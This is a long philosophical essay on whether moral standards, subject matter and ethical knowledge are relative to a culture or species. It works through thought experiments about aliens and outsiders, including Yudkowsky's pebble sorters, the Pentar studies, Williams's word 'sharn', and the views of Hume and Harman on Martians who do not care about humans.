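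This question is hard to put into words. If she asks which concept she *ought* to use, the answer may well be "ought", and if she asks which she *ought** to use, it may well be "ought*". Neither answer seems to settle anything, because each uses one of the concepts to judge between them. She could ask which concept is *better*, or which one she has most *reason* to use, but the twins could have their own versions of these words too. An ordinary conflict between two standards is easier to describe, because someone who thinks a move is good chess but bad manners can still ask what they ought to do. The woman has no further word that both sides understand the same way.

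One might conclude that there is no real question here, only two ways of guiding action and a choice between them. Eklund takes this view seriously, but he thinks many realists want reality itself to favour some ways of acting. That would mean little if the twins could make true judgements with their own concept and act as well by its standard as we do by ours. He therefore examines the idea, implied by Wedgwood's theory, that all concepts with the role of "ought" must have the same reference. This would remove the problem, but realists' need for the idea is not evidence that it is true.

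### Ninety-one pebbles

In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined aliens for whom the opposite verdict seems natural. They care only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They think the only justified reason to eat or have children is to sort more pebbles. They approve of heaps of 23 or 29, but they can't say what makes a heap correct. A great leader once declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Centuries later, the best-educated sorters came to feel that 91 was incorrect, and they scattered all those heaps.

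The sorters are responding to prime numbers, and 91 is not prime, since it is 7 × 13. Two countries later fought a war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 19 next to a heap of 103. The argument is good because 19 × 103 = 1,957, and it persuaded both sides, though neither could have explained why it was good. So the sorters make real mistakes and real progress without a definition of what they are looking for. The "Heap Relativists" among them, who say that opinions about pebbles merely drift with fashion, are wrong about 91.

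Yudkowsky wrote with artificial intelligence in mind, and his sorters confidently expect any sufficiently clever machine to build correct heaps.

He thinks that the sorters do not contradict humans about morality. Their words for a correct heap or a life well spent refer to something about prime numbers, and he marks such words with a "p-". A human can agree that a heap of 13 is p-right, and a sorter could agree that saving a child is right. But they could agree on every such fact and still come into conflict. If the sorters wanted to pull down a hospital to get its stones, humans would resist because destroying a hospital is wrong. The sorters might accept that it is wrong and still see no reason to stop, because they care about whether it is p-wrong.

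The sorters and the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth both use their words to guide their lives, but we are much more inclined to say that the sorters have changed the subject. The twins argue about promises and people's well-being, as humans do, whereas the sorters argue about heaps. This suggests that when people judge whether two species disagree, they rely partly on what each species' words apply to. If so, a word's role in guiding action may not be enough to fix its subject matter, contrary to what Wedgwood believes. He can reply that the sorters are making plans too, though very bad ones. Darwin's bees, which treat killing their brothers as a duty, are closer to the twins than to the sorters.

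### Why Yudkowsky denies that he is a relativist

In "No License To Be Human" (2008), Yudkowsky rejects the idea that things are right because humans approve of them. On his account, "right" refers to a particular standard concerned with lives, happiness, fairness and much else that humans care about. If someone altered every human brain so that people enjoyed killing, killing would still be wrong, and the altered people would just have stopped caring about what is right. Likewise, 91 would still be divisible by 7 if everyone began to call it "prime". He says he sides with humans against the pebble sorters because the human side is right, not because it is human.

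Yudkowsky is right that his view differs from most relativism. It does not allow the same act to be right for one culture and wrong for another, and it allows a whole society to be wrong. But it does imply that subject matter is relative, since he thinks the sorters' most important words stand for something different from ours. Whether to call this relativism is partly a choice of label. Horgan and Timmons would call it that, because their "conceptual relativism" covers any view on which two groups' words differ too much in meaning for either to translate the other's.

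Critics have also objected that the two species are in symmetrical positions. A sorter could say just as confidently that it builds prime heaps because they are p-right, not because sorters like them. One reader of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* commented that even if some pattern determines what the sorters want, there is no particular reason to follow that pattern over another. Yudkowsky can answer that there are excellent reasons to save a child and none to build a heap, but the sorters can reply that they have excellent p-reasons to build one. This raises Eklund's question again, and Yudkowsky doesn't think humans need a neutral answer to it before they can trust their own judgements. He may be right, but his view will disappoint anyone who hoped to show the sorters that they were making a mistake.

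Some readers think that truly rational sorters would notice their mistake unaided, just as people sometimes collect stamps for years and then decide that it is pointless. But collectors usually decide this because something else matters more to them, such as time with their friends, and the sorters value nothing besides heaps. Showing that the sorters are irrational would require a standard that binds anything that reasons, which Kant and Korsgaard try to provide.

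Another commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* remarked that the basis of human morality is presumably much more complicated than a preference for primes. If so, it's harder to be sure that all humans have the same standard in mind. Two sorters who argue about 1,957 are clearly applying the same standard, but Putnam and Nozick may have been applying two complicated standards that only partly overlap. Yudkowsky argued in another post that month that humans share enough psychology for most of their moral disputes to be real disagreements. This is plausible for many disputes, but it means that whether two people disagree depends on a psychological fact that they may be unable to check.

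### Horace, the Mamilons and the Pentars

Horgan and Timmons appeal to common-sense intuitions about their cases, which they describe as empirical evidence that other evidence could outweigh. Psychologists and philosophers have since asked people directly for their intuitions. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), report that earlier studies had mostly found people to be objectivists. In one of those studies, about 78% of participants said that if two people disagreed about hitting others for no reason, one had to be right and the other wrong.

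But the two people in such stories usually seem to come from the same society. If someone says that January is a winter month and someone else denies it, most listeners will assume that one of them is mistaken, until they learn that the second speaker is Australian. Joshua Knobe ran the new studies with Sarkissian, John Park, David Tien and Jennifer Wright. In the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010), he explains that the team expected something similar in ethics, with people turning more towards relativism the more they engage with other perspectives.

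In the first study, students read about Horace, who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and Dylan, who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. In each case, a classmate thinks the act is wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible. For one group of students, this other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their own college. For a second group, he was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon. For a third, he was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Students rated their agreement with the statement that at least one of the two judges must be wrong, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

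| Participants | Sam | Mamilon | Pentar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223 students in New York, each of whom read about one judge | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 61 students in Charleston, each of whom read about all three | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

People who see all the versions of a question together often give consistent answers if they regard the difference as irrelevant. The students in the second group still gave different answers, so they apparently thought the judge's background was relevant. A study of 151 students in Singapore found a weaker version of the same pattern. The judge's identity accounted for about 4% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 16% in New York.

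Sarkissian and colleagues also checked whether people are relativists about everything. They asked 88 students at Duke University about a classmate and a Mamilon who disagreed about whether pasta grows on trees or whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. The mean rating was 5.5, so most thought that somebody had to be wrong. When the disagreement was about robbing the Red Cross or breaking a promise to take a sick child to hospital, the mean was 3.3. In a further study, 90 students were also less inclined to call one of the two beliefs incorrect when the disagreement was moral than when it was about pasta or Napoleon, but more inclined to say that one of the judges had no good reason for the belief.

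### What were the participants answering?

A Pentar who thinks Horace did nothing wrong might not understand what it is to kill a child. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, suspected that participants had assumed something like this. They reproduced the original pattern and then changed the design. In one study, they varied whether the alien could understand the harmful action. With these changes, most participants gave objectivist answers. Sousa and colleagues think that people are objectivists about harmful actions they regard as unjust. So at least some of the apparent relativism in the original studies probably came from doubts about what the alien understood.

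Even without such doubts, students could give a low rating for several reasons. One might think that the Pentar's word "permissible" means something like "no obstacle to making pentagons", which would be relativity of subject matter. Another might think that nobody is ever correct about morality, or might want to avoid condemning a stranger. Thomas Pölzler and other critics have argued that many of the questions in this research are poor measures of belief in objective moral truth. The ratings also varied widely around the averages. In the New York study, those for the Pentar had a standard deviation of 2.28 on a seven-point scale.

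A study by Sarkissian and colleagues does help to separate these views. They told 118 students either that the killer and the stabber were American or that they were Algerian. The agents' nationality made little difference overall to the students' answers, but the judge's identity made a large difference. Thompson's relativity of standards would predict a different result, because Horace is human whoever judges him, and a Pentar who correctly understood the human standard could not truly say that Horace did nothing wrong by it. If the students were relativists at all, they seem to have treated moral judgements as relative to the judge.

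Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe (2018) found that, in some of these cases, people say that two speakers disagree but deny that at least one of them must be saying something incorrect. In their Moral Twin Earth argument, Horgan and Timmons infer from the appearance of disagreement that the human and the twin are contradicting each other, but many ordinary speakers apparently do not make that inference. This finding supports philosophers like Elliott and Isserow, who think that disagreement does not require a shared meaning.

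More recent work suggests that people have no single view on whether morality is objective. *Signaling intolerance* (Moss et al., 2025) describes evidence that the same person may treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, and that people's answers also depend on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) likewise reports that intuitions about relativism vary widely. These findings weaken any argument that starts from "common sense" intuitions about aliens.

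The data are evidence about how people use moral words, so they bear more on relativity of subject matter than on relativity of standards. They could not show that a Pentar has no reason to spare a child, any more than a survey could show that 91 is prime. They also don't directly test Horgan and Timmons's example, because Pentars, who care about pentagons and not about love, are much more like the pebble sorters than the moral twins. A better test would describe beings who care about one another's well-being as humans do and have reflected just as carefully, but think that a promise outweighs two other leaking roofs.

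## The visitor to a closed society and knowledge from outside

Doubts about what a Pentar could understand lead to relativity of access, and so to the question of how much a being must share with a people to know the ethical truths they know. Philosophers have mostly looked for an answer in cases of human strangers, and many start from a few of Wittgenstein's short examples.

### The wood sellers and the lion

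In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), an imagined critic asks whether Wittgenstein is letting human agreement decide what is true. Wittgenstein answers in §241 that what people *say* is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use, which is agreement in form of life and not in opinions. In §242 he adds that people who communicate must agree in many of their judgements as well as in their definitions. Suppose two carpenters define a metre in the same way but get very different lengths for every table, however carefully they work. It would soon be unclear whether they were both measuring. Carpenters can argue about the length of one table because they agree about most others.

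Although neither remark mentions ethics, they suggest that people can argue about whether an act was cruel only if they agree about many other cases. But their agreement doesn't make an act cruel, just as the carpenters' agreement doesn't make a table a metre long.

In notes that his editors published as *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1956), Wittgenstein imagines people who pile up logs to any height and charge for them by the area of ground the pile covers. They explain that of course anyone who buys more wood must pay more. If a stack two metres high on two square metres of ground is spread out to half a metre high, the same logs cover eight square metres and cost four times as much. If someone showed the sellers this, they might just say that now it is a lot of wood. Wittgenstein suggests we would say that they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood".

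This would be relativity of subject matter, but about quantity. The example leaves open whether charging this way is fair, and even whether anyone could live like this. In "Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity" (1965), Barry Stroud points out that the sellers would apparently have to believe that a plank contains more wood lying flat than standing on its edge. They become harder to understand as one tries to fill in more of their life.

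Wittgenstein also remarks that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Just before this, he describes a traveller who masters the language of a country with entirely strange traditions and still does not understand the people. These remarks are about understanding, too. If humans understood nothing that a lion said, they would have no grounds for thinking that its ethics differed from theirs, or that it had any. The Martian who promised to mend a roof is more like the people of the strange country than like the lion, since an interpreter can at least translate its words. The traveller knows what the people are saying but has no idea why some things matter to them and others do not.

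### How to go on calling things kind

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell uses another of Wittgenstein's examples to argue that nobody can learn what kindness is from a rule alone. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is doing the same as before. Nothing he did up to 1,000 rules this out, because he could have said "I'm adding 2 each time" at any point and meant it. All the evidence that a pupil who goes on correctly has a mental mechanism making him do so also stops at 1,000, so supposing that there is one does not help.

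McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that people will write 1,002, but that our confidence rests only on the fact that people react alike. He quotes the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who lists reactions that people must share to use words in the same way, such as a sense of humour and a sense of what is outrageous. Cavell calls all this the "whirl of organism".

Addition at least has a formula, but McDowell thinks kindness has none. Kindness involves attending to people's feelings, but sometimes someone else's right matters most, and a fully kind person can tell when it does. However carefully she wrote down her rules, a case would turn up in which following them mechanically struck her as wrong. If a friend has just given a dreadful speech, it may be kind to mention his one good joke. If he is going to give the speech again tomorrow, it may be kinder to tell him the truth,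 though there are exceptions to that too.

Children learn from a few examples and some explanation of why each act was the thing to do, and then apply what they have learned to new cases. According to McDowell, this learning depends on a common human nature and shared forms of life.

Suppose a Martian never feels grief, embarrassment or gratitude. It studies 10,000 acts that humans have called kind and finds that most of them relieved somebody's distress. At a funeral it slips the widow a drug that makes her cheerful, and it thinks this is kind in the same way as the acts it studied. The guests are appalled and talk about how much she loved her husband. The Martian doesn't understand why this should make her distress worth having, and in the end the guests can only ask whether it sees that it does.

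This supports relativity of access, though less strongly than it may seem to. A Martian that continued the number series as humans do would already share some human reactions, so it might be able to pick up others. McDowell says that seeing a case in the right light can take effort, and that a skilful description sometimes gets someone to see it that way. The Martian might also find a better pattern in its 10,000 cases. In "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples, so the ordinary facts must contain some pattern that learners can pick up. McDowell can reply that only someone who shares a kind person's concerns would notice the pattern. That is plausible in the case of the widow, but then the Martian's ignorance depends on what it can care about, or imagine caring about,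 and this might change.

McDowell's argument also does not imply that kindness is a virtue only by human standards. He grants that people feel a kind of vertigo when they realize that only shared reactions keep them going on in the same way, as if neither arithmetic nor ethics were objective after all. He thinks the vertigo comes from trying to judge our practices from outside them, and that the cure is to stop trying. This is easier with arithmetic, because nobody can describe in any detail a successful life in which people add as the pupil does. It is much easier to describe the pack of reasoning wolves that admires any wolf clever enough to eat without hunting.

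### A boy in a dead man's chair

The English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an outsider who understands much more than the Martian at the funeral. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he describes a "hypertraditional" society, whose members all use the same ethical concepts and never ask whether they should. These are **thick concepts**, which both describe and evaluate, as "brutality" and "gratitude" do. The facts determine whether such a concept applies, and if it does, this often gives someone a reason to act.

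Williams calls one of the society's concepts F. Suppose, for example, that people in a remote valley have the word "sharn". They call a boy sharn if he sits in a dead man's chair or finishes a story that an elder has begun, but not if he wears his dead father's coat. A visitor is baffled at first, but after some years he understands that being sharn is, roughly, taking a place that nobody has given you yet, and that the boy's family had given him the coat. He can now predict that people will call a girl sharn for answering a greeting meant for her mother. But he sees nothing wrong with what she did, and he never calls anyone sharn himself.

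Williams sees no reason to think that such a concept can always be split into a neutral description, which anyone could apply, and an attitude of disapproval. Hilary Putnam argued similarly, according to First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy*, that nobody could state the descriptive meaning of "cruel" without using the word or a synonym. "Causing deep suffering" won't do, because early doctors caused a great deal of suffering without being cruel. So the visitor has to grasp, at least in imagination, why the valley people's word matters to them, or he will not know how to apply it to new cases.

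Williams thinks that the valley people can *know* that the boy is sharn. They believe it, and they would not have believed it if the elder had asked the boy to finish the story. In this they are like someone who sees that a die has come up six. Knowledge also requires truth, and one might object that the visitor cannot call the belief true unless he is willing to say "The boy is sharn" himself. Williams answers with an example of school slang. Suppose that pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds" and that only pupils may use the name. An outsider cannot properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but he can say that a pupil who says so has spoken the truth. Williams admits that thick concepts are more complicated, since the outsider has another name for the building while the visitor has no other word for being sharn, but he does not think this stops the visitor from calling the belief true.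 As *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* explains, he thinks a judgement that uses a thick concept such as infidelity can be straightforwardly true or false.

A harder objection is that the valley people might all be mistaken. A visitor who doesn't believe in magic can say that nobody in the valley has ever cursed a cow, because a claim to have cursed a cow is a claim about causes. Perhaps "The boy is sharn" likewise implies that what he did was *wrong*, which the visitor denies. Williams thinks this depends on how we see the valley people. If we see them as looking for a truth about values that all human beings, and perhaps other creatures, are looking for too, then their judgements have implications they have never considered, and they probably lack knowledge. If we see their judgements as part of the way they have come to live, then those judgements need not have such implications,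 and the people can have knowledge. Williams prefers the second view.

Williams concludes that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. Suppose a road reaches the valley, and some of the young people begin to ask whether anyone should live by the idea of being sharn. In time they can no longer use the word sincerely, so they can no longer form beliefs like their old one about the boy. That belief has not become false, and they have not found out that they never knew it. They will probably use more general concepts such as "right" instead, but Williams thinks that the facts do not guide the use of these concepts in the same way, so these do not give them new knowledge to replace the old. He also thinks that trying to stop people from reflecting could only lead to disaster, and that people who lose ethical knowledge may gain a better understanding of themselves and their history.

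### What the visitor lacks

If Williams is right, the valley people have knowledge that the visitor lacks, but it is hard to say what he fails to know. Suppose he and the elders separately judge 100 new cases, and he agrees with them on 96, as often as they agree with one another. He knows which acts they call sharn, and he can say that they speak truly when they call them that. But he does not treat any of this as a reason to keep quiet while an elder tells a story. He seems to differ from the elders in how he lives, and little, if at all, in what he knows.

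McDowell could not say this about kindness, because he holds that anyone who fails to act kindly has not seen the situation exactly as a kind person does. A kind person may miss a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble, and at that moment the party does not strike her as a reason to leave him. In McDowell's view, someone who knows the same facts and goes to the party has only a clouded appreciation of them. By this standard, a visitor who could identify every kind act but felt no inclination to do any would know less about kindness than the people he was studying.

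This dispute is partly about what to call knowledge, but it may not be only about that. Suppose two elders disagree about whether an act was sharn, and each tells the other to look again. The visitor can report both views. To find out who is right, he has to look at the act with their concerns in mind, and it is unclear how long he could do this well without coming to share those concerns.

The visitor has a great advantage over a Martian, because he has known elders, inheritances and shame in his own life. Williams's case therefore counts against the strong form of relativity of access between human societies, the view that outsiders cannot know the truths at all. A Martian that had never felt anything like shame might not get more than 60 cases out of 100 right, and we cannot tell from the story of the valley whether it would.

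### What any investigator could discover

The visitor and the valley people can agree about how much the dead man's chair weighs, and Williams thinks a Martian could agree with them too. He holds that science can aim at an "absolute conception" of the world, one that any investigators could reach, however different from us. It would leave out, as far as possible, whatever depends on a particular point of view. Humans know that grass is green, for instance, but an alien without colour vision could still be an excellent physicist. The absolute conception would also help explain how humans can see colours and do science.

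If scientists ended up agreeing, the best explanation might be that the way things are had guided them to the same answer. Williams thinks this could not be the best explanation of agreement in ethics, even if all humans came to agree. Ethics depends on a point of view, but so does colour, so he does not rest his claim on that alone. A scientific explanation of colour vision gives people no reason to distrust it, since it shows how seeing colours helps them find their way around the physical world. An explanation of why the valley has the word "sharn" would show only that the word helps people there find their way around *one* social world. It would leave open the ethical question of whether theirs is a good way to live.

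Williams thinks that only human nature could make ethics objective at this level. Facts about people's needs and motives might show that one kind of life is best for human beings. He doubts that they will, because he expects them to fit many different kinds of life. If they did, the resulting ethics would be mainly about humans, as Thompson thinks ethics is. Williams expects that it would connect us with extraterrestrials only through rules of mutual restraint, like those of a non-aggression treaty.

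Putnam was puzzled that Williams, like him, rejected the older arguments for separating facts from values but still drew a sharp line between science and ethics. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internal realism*, Putnam argued that scientists cannot work without judging simplicity, elegance and explanatory force, and that these judgements are all partly evaluative.

Suppose human and Martian astronomers have the same 50 sightings of a comet. Infinitely many curves pass through all 50 points, and each team chooses the one it finds simplest. If the two species judge simplicity differently, they may choose different orbits. Williams could reply that the next sighting will probably count against at least one of these orbits, whereas no later event counts against either side when people argue about whether it is good to live by the idea of being sharn. Putnam could answer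 that some rival theories fit every possible observation, and that only values such as simplicity can decide between them. Putnam's answer seems right, but it only weakens the contrast between science and ethics, because observations first rule out a great many theories.

Williams concedes that an explanation of human beliefs may have to use concepts that not every alien could share. How much this concession weakens his position depends on what the absolute conception is supposed to contain, which he and Putnam never settled. In his *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'* (2001), Putnam was still explaining why he had taken Williams to be talking about physics and not about science more broadly.

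Putnam did not want to make science relative to human beings, and he opposed relativism about ethics as firmly as relativism about knowledge. He thought people could rationally discuss value judgements and get them right. If so, the fact that a belief depends on human values does not show that it holds only for humans. That removes one reason to think Martians have their own ethics, though it gives no reason to expect them to share ours.

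### The samurai and the Martian next door

Williams thinks that people can appropriately judge some ways of life other than their own. If members of one society learn that another sacrifices captives, they may be horrified without having misunderstood anything. Whether they can judge another way of life as right or wrong depends, he thinks, on whether it is a "real option", one that they could take up in their own circumstances without deceiving themselves or losing their grip on reality. The life of a medieval samurai is not a real option for anyone now. According to his "relativism of distance", words like "right" and "wrong" are out of place when people consider such a remote outlook as a whole.

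Scientific theories are different. Nobody today could go back to believing in phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, but the theory is still false. Williams also thinks justice may be an exception, because modern ideas of justice descend from older ones, so people today may still be able to ask whether a past society was unjust. He thinks mere distance in space no longer counts, since every human culture is now in contact with others. *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture on his philosophy, finds that he never changed his mind about his relativism or about reflection destroying knowledge.

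The relativism of distance differs from relativity of standards. Someone who accepts it thinks there is little point in grading the samurai's whole way of life, but need not say that samurai had their own correct standards. If humans knew of Martians only through telescopes, Martian life would obviously not be a real option for humans. It would still not be one if Martians moved in next door but lived in a way no human body could manage, so by Williams's definition, oddly, humans should not call it right or wrong. Yet the neighbours would have to decide whether Martians might hold noisy assemblies at three in the morning. Williams says the most important question is whether people have to settle what life one group or the other will live. Human cultures usually have to settle this when each could in principle take up some of the other's ways, but two species might have to when neither can,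 and his definition seems to have been made for the human case.

### Questions that every human life raises

Martha Nussbaum thinks that people from different societies have much more to argue about than relativists suppose. In *Non-Relative Virtues* (1987), she begins with Aristotle's account of how words come to refer to things. People hear a noise in the clouds and call it "thunder" before anyone knows what it is, so someone who says that Zeus makes it and someone who has a scientific explanation are giving rival accounts of the same noise. Nussbaum thinks virtue words work similarly. Each gets its reference from a sphere of experience that comes up in more or less any human life, and in which everyone has to act somehow. For example, everyone has some attitude towards their own death. "Courage" first refers to whatever it is to respond well to danger and death, and people can then argue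 about what that involves.

On this approach, the word "sharn" is part of the valley's answer to a question the visitor also faces, about one's own standing among other people. He and the elders give competing answers, and some answers are worse than others. Nussbaum agrees with Aristotle that the Greek city of Cyme had a stupid law, which required a court to convict a man of murder if enough of his accuser's relatives testified against him.

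Nussbaum accepts that a shared question may have more than one good answer. She also accepts that culture shapes experiences such as hunger and sexual desire, so people do not all start from the same neutral evidence. But she thinks the experiences overlap enough for a debate to begin. People from different parts of the world do discuss hunger or fair distribution as shared problems. *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue* tries out her approach by comparing Aristotle's account of friendship with one based on contemporary ideas. However, all this evidence comes from humans, and Nussbaum claims only that these spheres of experience are common to human lives.

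She reads Aristotle as saying that gods lack our concept of justice because they have never experienced the limits that give it its point. She thinks an immortal being would have such different values and virtues that it makes no sense to treat it as part of "the same search for good". If so, the subject matter of ethics is still relative, since it differs between mortal and immortal beings.

This seems too sweeping, because by her own method it should depend on which spheres of experience the being encounters. She also counts dependence on the outside world, practical reason and sociability as essential to human life, and an immortal Martian could have all three. The first two columns below are from her list, and the third applies them to a Martian that can neither die nor feel pain.

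| Sphere of experience | Virtue | The Martian |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of serious damage, especially death | Courage | It can still fear losing a limb or a friendship. |
| Bodily appetites and their pleasures | Moderation | It has no use for this unless it has appetites. |
| Distribution of limited resources | Justice | It has to share timber if there is not enough for every roof. |
| Slights and damages | Mildness of temper | Others can still insult it or break its tools. |
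| The good and bad fortune of others | Proper judgement | It can envy a neighbour or be glad for one. |

Such a Martian could take part in most of a human argument about justice, though it would have little to say about facing death. Being unable to feel pain would probably matter less than being immortal, since much of what people fear, such as losing a friendship, does not involve bodily pain. But extending Nussbaum's approach to Martians shows only that they and humans could share a debate. Thompson could accept the whole table and still hold that a good response to scarce timber differs between humans and Martians.

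### Who "we" are

Much of this dispute is about what "we" share, so it depends on who "we" are. Meredith Williams reports that interpreters of Wittgenstein disagree about whether a form of life is empirical or transcendental. On the empirical reading, "we" are a group that someone could study, such as a culture or a species. On the transcendental reading, a form of life is part of what makes thought and language possible, so it does not distinguish one group of thinkers from another.

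*Who are we?* (2015) explains that Jonathan Lear found both aspects in Wittgenstein. In "The Disappearing 'We'" (1984), Lear considers the idea that 7 + 5 = 12 only because we are "so minded", which suggests that beings minded differently might get another correct answer. But when we try to describe such beings, they seem either to be making mistakes or, like the wood sellers, to mean something else. No alternative is left for "we" to contrast with, so the word drops out, leaving just the fact that 7 + 5 = 12. According to Rogonyan, Bernard Williams also read Wittgenstein's "we" as transcendental and concluded that there is no meaningful alternative to its view of the world. Weyls's *Wittgenstein* (2002) notes that Lear compares Wittgenstein with Kant, and that Stroud was unwilling to take the comparison as far.

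McDowell's argument about shared reactions excludes the visitor if "we" means a culture, and the Martian if it means a species. If "we" includes any being that humans could interpret, the strong form of relativity of access is hard to defend. Humans could say that a being was permanently unable to know what they know about kindness only if they understood it well enough to tell whether it was thinking about kindness. They could not say this of a being they did not understand at all, such as Wittgenstein's lion.

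Lear's argument is convincing about 7 + 5 but much less so about "sharn", because the visitor can describe an alternative in detail and lives by one. McDowell says that people only partly share the whirl of organism, which suggests there is no single "we" for every concept. Anyone who trades by counting probably has the reactions needed for "add 2". Someone may have to understand grief and embarrassment, at least in imagination, to use "kind" correctly, and a sympathetic Martian might do this better than some humans. Someone would probably have to live in the valley to call a boy sharn and mean it.

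## Whether humans and aliens can wrong each other

Suppose a Martian ship lands on a farm. The crew need fuel, so they pull down the barn and burn it while the farmer begs them to stop. They understand him, but their kind gives a stranger's plea no weight when reasoning about what to do. If standards are relative to a life form, these Martians may have reasoned well. The farmer will say both that they did wrong and that they wronged *him*. These are different complaints, and a relativist may have to reject one or both.

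### Creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry*, Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that they can never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us in dealing with them, and that they could own nothing against our will. If a human wanted a creature's winter store of nuts, the creature would have to hand them over at once, and taking them might be unkind but could not be theft.

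This follows from Hume's view that all the merit of justice comes from its usefulness to society. If everything anyone could want were freely available, nobody would have thought of property. After a shipwreck, survivors may seize whatever will keep them afloat, regardless of who owned it. He thinks that rules restraining how we treat the weaker creatures would be useless too, because breaking them would never cause any inconvenience.

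The lack of such rules doesn't inconvenience us, but the creatures would find them very useful. Hume leaves this out because he thinks a society requires some degree of equality, so the creatures are not part of ours. His argument therefore depends on defining society by who already has power, which excludes those who most need justice.

For Hume, whether justice applies depends on circumstances, specifically relative power, rather than species. Rational creatures as strong as humans would come under justice, and he expects justice to spread as separate societies begin to deal with one another for mutual advantage. He also applies this view to relations between humans. The great superiority of Europeans over "barbarous Indians", he writes, tempted them to imagine they were that much stronger, and to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that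 he thinks they were mistaken, but apparently only about how superior they were. On his account, a conqueror who really was invincible would commit no injustice.

If nothing on Earth can damage the Martian ship, the farmer is now the weaker creature. On this account, only the crew's compassion could protect him, and Martians may or may not feel compassion.

### Visitors with no concern for us

In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), Gilbert Harman imagines intelligent aliens who don't care about humans. The fact that an action would hurt a human gives them no reason to avoid it. He thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would still resist them, and we could call them terrible enemies and even destroy them.

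Harman's claim is about the moral "ought" that connects an agent with an act, as in "The Martians ought not to burn the barn." He does not object to three other uses of the word. People who had watched the ship approaching might say that it ought to land by noon, meaning that they expect it to, or that the crew ought to choose the flat field, meaning that this would best serve the crew's own purposes. They might also say that barns ought not to burn down, meaning that it is bad when they do.

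Harman calls judgements of this last sort inner judgements. He thinks they imply that the agent has a reason to act in the way described and that the speaker endorses this reason. He takes reasons to come from an agent's goals, desires or intentions, and the visitors have none that would give them a reason not to hurt humans. He acknowledges that he assumes without argument that Kant was wrong to think reason alone could provide one.

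Harman's relativism is a claim about the form of inner judgements. A dog may be large for a chihuahua and small for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply large. Similarly, he thinks an act is wrong of someone only in relation to motives that the agent, the speaker and the audience share. He suggests that these motives are intentions to keep an unspoken agreement, provided that others keep it too.

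Some humans are outside the agreement as well. Harman describes a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was brought up to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. His next job is to kill a bank manager, Ortcutt, and he would only laugh at a moral appeal on Ortcutt's behalf. Harman thinks it would misuse language to say that this man ought not to kill Ortcutt, though one may call him a criminal and say that the killing is wrong. A relativist of Foot's kind could agree with Harman about the Martians but would disagree about this man, since Foot thinks a human who gives no weight to justice reasons badly, whatever he cares about.

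In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Lomasky accepts that there is something odd about remonstrating with the gangster, but he thinks the remark is only pointless, not senseless. He compares the gangster with a man who frightens a child by stroking his hair, and whose brain damage prevents him from understanding any criticism. It makes no sense to say that this man ought not to have done it, whereas the gangster understands moral criticism and rejects it. Telling someone else that the gangster ought not to kill can also be useful. Lomasky imagines a listener who is horrified by murder but also believes that people should keep their promises, including a contract to kill. Hearing "He ought not to kill Ortcutt" might help this listener make up his mind. In the same way, a villager who was thinking of showing the Martians to the next barn might learn something from hearing "They ought not to burn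 it."

This explains the oddness better than Harman does, but it leaves his assumption about reasons untouched. He makes that assumption explicit in a later note, *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, where he describes asking students to suppose that invulnerable Martians do not care about humans and have no reason whatsoever to spare them. Some students say that it would not be wrong of these Martians to harm people. Others say that it would be, but take it back when he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. A third kind of student objects to the example, having taken "no reason" to mean no selfish reason, and cannot see how the Martians could lack a *moral* reason. Harman uses the exchange to find out who is a relativist. The example works well for that, but for the same reason it cannot persuade anyone to become one, since a Kantian will deny that there could be Martians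 who fit the description.

Power also matters to Harman's theory, as Lomasky explains it, though less directly than to Hume's. Harman suggests that people of unequal strength and wealth reach their unspoken agreement through a kind of bargaining. Everyone benefits from a ban on harm, but the rich and strong would lose from an extensive duty of mutual aid. This difference might explain why most people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. Christopher New objects, Lomasky reports, that a strong man with no property has little to gain from a ban on harm. Martians whom nobody can hurt would have even less to gain, so if they did not care about humans, they would have no reason to enter the agreement.

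### One fact with two ends

Even if the crew ought not to have burned the barn, it does not follow that they wronged the farmer. Thompson explains the difference in *What is it to Wrong Someone?* (2004) with the example of Sylvia, whom it would be wrong to kill in order to use her organs to save five people who need transplants. Thompson points out that it would still be wrong to kill her if this saved several other people from being murdered, so the reason is not that a murder is a worse event than several natural deaths. The killer owes it *to Sylvia* not to kill her, and this limits what he may do even for the most admirable purpose.

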